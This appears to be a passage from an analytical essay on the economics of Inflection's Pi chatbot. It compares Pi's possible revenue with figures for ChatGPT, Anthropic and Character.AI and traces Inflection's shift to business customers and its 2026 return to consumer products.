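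These returns total about $1.77 billion, with $338 million for the first round (1.5 × $225 million) and $1.43 billion for the second (1.1 × $1.3 billion). Microsoft paid $650 million, which would have left Inflection to find another $1.1 billion. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* says that Inflection made up the difference from cash on hand. Some of it may instead have come from Microsoft's larger line of credit, and investors who had contributed cloud credit may not have been repaid in cash. But if most of the money came from Inflection's reserves, the company had spent only a few hundred million dollars in two years and gave up Pi with most of its funding intact, before it had to pay for the next generation of models.

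## The case that a consumer chatbot can pay for itself

Inflection's founders decided that they could not fund Pi on their own, but Pi's defenders could argue that a chatbot pays for itself once its audience is large enough. OpenAI is the obvious test of this, with more than 100 million people and business accounts now paying for ChatGPT. Pi's defenders could also argue that a modest audience is enough if the company stops training frontier models. Inflection moved in that direction after March 2024, and Character.AI did the same a few months later.

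### How many people pay for ChatGPT

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, twelve times as many as in November 2023. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it had more than 100 million paid subscriptions, or about one for every twelve weekly users. That total includes both individual and business subscriptions, and OpenAI has not said how many there are of each.

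The figures from February 2026 are a better guide to what consumers do. ChatGPT then had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, a paying share of about 5.6%. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* adds that more than nine million business users were also paying. Including them, the number of paying users rose from about 59 million to 100 million in nine months, an increase of roughly 70% rather than the doubling implied by the headline figures.

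ChatGPT's consumer share of 5.6% is close to the 5% assumed earlier for Pi, but it is slightly high because it divides subscribers by weekly users. ChatGPT must have more monthly users than weekly ones, so the share of monthly users who pay must be smaller.

The Information reported early in 2026 that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. Growth slowed after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and some users complained that the model was only a modest improvement and had a colder personality than its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth recovered after two updates made the model warmer and better at workplace tasks. ChatGPT passed a billion users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

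This episode gives some support to Inflection's belief that people care how a chatbot talks to them, though it is hard to say how much because the updates improved two things at once. It also supports the CMA's view that larger companies could add EQ if their users wanted it, since OpenAI needed only a couple of updates to do so.

### What subscriptions and advertising bring in

OpenAI does not publish its subscription revenue. If each of February's 50 million consumer subscribers paid $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year. At the same price, December's 100 million subscriptions, which include business accounts, would bring in $24 billion a year. Either estimate could be too high or too low, because OpenAI also sells cheaper and more expensive plans.

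Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace, often measured over a single month. On the $20 assumption, subscriptions would account for about half of that revenue, and consumers for less than half.

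Advertising brings in much less. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in August, less than 200 days after the first ads appeared, and said that ads helped to keep a free version available. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may reflect a few days of unusually heavy spending by shops.

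ChatGPT's $2 billion a year in advertising revenue is about 14 cents a month for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. By the rough estimate made earlier, serving a Pi user cost between 12 cents and $1.22 a month. Even if Suleyman had been willing to accept ads, advertising at ChatGPT's rate would have covered Pi's inference costs only at the very bottom of that range. But ChatGPT's advertising business is less than a year old and may eventually earn much more per user.

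### OpenAI's account of how revenue grows

In January, Friar (2026) argued in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that computing power produces better models, better models attract more users, and those users bring in the revenue that pays for more computing power. Friar supports this with three years of figures, in which computing capacity is measured by the electrical power the machines can draw, in gigawatts. The last column is revenue divided by capacity.

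| Year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes that more computing power would have brought in customers and revenue faster. That may be true, but the figures would look much the same if OpenAI had bought capacity when it expected demand.

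These figures also count against the idea that size alone makes a chatbot profitable, which would require revenue to grow faster than costs. OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold in two years while its computing capacity grew 9.5-fold, so revenue per gigawatt barely rose. A gigawatt may have become cheaper or more productive over that time, and some of the capacity went to training models that had yet to earn anything. Still, the figures give little sign that revenue was growing faster than computing costs.

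### Whether ChatGPT's users cover the cost

OpenAI lost far more in 2026 than in the year before. In the third quarter, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, takes the loss figure from the Financial Times. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35, including the shares it gave to employees, for every dollar of revenue.

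OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, about 80% above its forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expected revenue of about $35 billion, which implies total cash spending of about $80 billion. Even if all of that revenue had come from consumers, it would have covered less than half of the spending.

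OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes that quarter's revenue growth of nearly 50% to demand for newer models and enterprise products. No current split between consumer and business revenue appears to be public.

OpenAI may still make money on the average ChatGPT user. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says the company's cash goes mainly to huge contracts for computing power and to developing hardware, including a custom chip and a consumer device it has yet to release. A company that only kept today's ChatGPT running might well make a profit. But Friar says people come to ChatGPT because the models keep improving, so a company that stopped paying for better ones would risk losing users.

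OpenAI expects its revenue to catch up with its costs. It has forecast revenue of about $105 billion for 2027, three times its 2026 revenue, but still expects to burn $40 billion that year. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* puts the company's forecast cash burn for the five years from 2026 at $278 billion. Most recently, however, annualized revenue was flat for two months to the end of November and about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

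Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter. Its results suggest that customers can nearly cover the cost of frontier models. But Anthropic has done especially well with business customers, so its results provide little evidence about whether consumers can cover that cost.

OpenAI's experience shows that tens of millions of people will pay for a chatbot, which was not obvious when Inflection was still undecided about a price. But it is a poor guide to what Pi would have earned, partly because OpenAI's audience is at least 200 times as large and partly because people are paying for something different. Friar writes that OpenAI introduced subscriptions because users wanted more capability and reliability, and describes people using ChatGPT for homework, budgets, code and work emails. Pi refused to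 write code or essays at its launch. OpenAI could also afford to wait for revenue because it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, whereas Inflection's founders gave up when they needed $2 billion.

### Inflection without its founders

Sean White replaced Suleyman as chief executive in March 2024. He brought in new managers and kept Pi running, but shifted the company's focus to business customers. Inflection capped free messages in August 2024 and also let Pi's users export their conversations. The export feature made it easier to switch to another chatbot, so a company hoping to make its money from Pi's users would have had reason not to offer it.

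In November 2024 White said that Inflection would no longer compete to build the next generation of AI models. In Tech Brew's March 2025 interview, *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, White said that the company was still producing models, some of them larger than its earlier ones. But it had given up the race to train on clusters of 500,000 or a million chips. White called the pursuit of human-level AI a distraction.

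The new business sold some of what had made Pi distinctive. White said many potential customers cared about conversational ability and wanted a model adapted to their company. Others, particularly in regulated industries, wanted to keep their data on their own machines. One customer, a wealth management firm, wanted both. Inflection bought two small companies, BoostKPI and Jelled.ai, to help its models work with business data, email and accounts, and partnered with the automation company UiPath.

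White told Tech Brew that "hundreds of people" were paying to use Inflection's API but gave no prices, so the API's revenue can't be estimated from that number. Pi itself was still free. White said this was partly because of the company's duties as a public benefit corporation and partly because Inflection learned from watching people use Pi.

Inflection returned to consumer products on 21 July 2026, when it announced Inflection AI Labs and its first experiment, Pi Journeys. The new product remembers a user's contacts and relationships and adapts to their stage of life. At the same time, Inflection updated the original Pi, improving its voice and memory and adding tools for reminders, to-do lists and shopping. These features are a modest version of the "chief of staff" Suleyman had wanted Pi to become.

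Pi now runs on several models that Inflection has fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. The company no longer relies on a single model of its own, according to VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval*. This should make Pi much cheaper to maintain, since Inflection does not have to pay for a new frontier model each time its rivals release one.

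This does not show that Pi pays for itself. Inflection's announcement gives no price, number of users or revenue for either product, and no such figures for Pi since March 2024 appear to be public. VentureBeat reports that Inflection uses its consumer products to test ideas quickly and planned to bring what it learned to business customers within six months. If so, Pi is closer to a research expense than a source of income. Pi's continued operation shows that a much smaller company can afford to run it, at least with limits on free use and money from other sources.

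Inflection also published a survey in which the average AI user reported using about two AI tools a day and three a week. If that is right, ChatGPT's dominance does not stop people from using a second chatbot, though they may not be willing to pay for one.

### Character.AI

Character.AI resembles Inflection more closely than OpenAI does. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021, trained their own models and built a chatbot that people used largely for companionship and entertainment. The basic service was free, but unlike Inflection, Character.AI also sold a subscription. From 2023, users could pay about $10 a month for faster replies and other extras.

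In August 2024, less than five months after the Microsoft deal, Google hired Character.AI's two founders and some of its research staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would use other companies' models more, because many more good ones were available than when it started. That October its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that the company had stopped competing to build large models because training had become too expensive even for a very well-funded start-up. It kept working on its product and on adapting existing models to it.

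Two companies with popular chatbots, one with a subscription and one without, had therefore made the same decision within months of each other. This strengthens the argument that frontier training was the problem. A subscription alone would probably not have kept Inflection competing at the frontier.

Character.AI's income since then suggests that cheaper models might not have been enough. In mid-2025 it had about 20 million monthly users, and press reports put its revenue at around $30 million a year, or $1.50 per user. If all of that came from $10 monthly subscriptions, about 250,000 people were paying, or 1.25% of users. Character.AI was also selling ads by then, so subscriptions probably brought in less than the full amount. The revenue figure is approximate and more than a year old, but it would have to be several times too low for Character.AI's paying share to be close to ChatGPT's.

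Character.AI's users may have been unusually reluctant to pay. Many were teenagers, who have little money, and people came mostly to talk with invented characters. Pi was supposed to help with real decisions, and adults who relied on it for advice might have paid more readily. Character.AI's teenage audience also became a serious liability. Families sued the company over harm to their children, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. White mentioned Character.AI's "really bad incidents" to Tech Brew when explaining why trust mattered to Inflection.

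### What Pi's audience might have paid

ChatGPT and Character.AI give a rough idea of what Pi's six million monthly users could have been worth to a company that had stopped training frontier models.

| If Pi had earned as much per user as | Revenue per user per year | Revenue from six million users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT from consumer subscriptions, February 2026 (5.6% paying, assuming $20 a month) | $13.33 | $80 million |
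| ChatGPT from advertising, before the 2026 holiday season | $1.67 | $10 million |
| Character.AI from all sources, mid-2025 | $1.50 | $9 million |

By the earlier estimate, Pi's inference would have cost between $9 million and $88 million a year, and Inflection also had about 70 employees to pay. If Pi no longer had to fund new models and had the same share of paying users as ChatGPT, it could have covered its inference across most of that range and, towards the lower end, its staff too. If it had instead earned the same revenue per user as Character.AI, it would have lost money even at the lowest estimate.

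By March 2024 Pi offered both companionship, like Character.AI, and general help, like ChatGPT. People might have paid for that combination, or they might have treated Pi as a pleasant free extra beside the assistant they paid for. Inflection could have found out by charging some users, but it never did before the deal.

It would also have been harder for Inflection to build Pi without its own models in 2023 than it would be now. When Inflection started, few companies offered a model good enough to build a rival to ChatGPT on, and the best belonged to OpenAI. By the time Pi Journeys appeared, a small company could choose from many capable models and adapt them.
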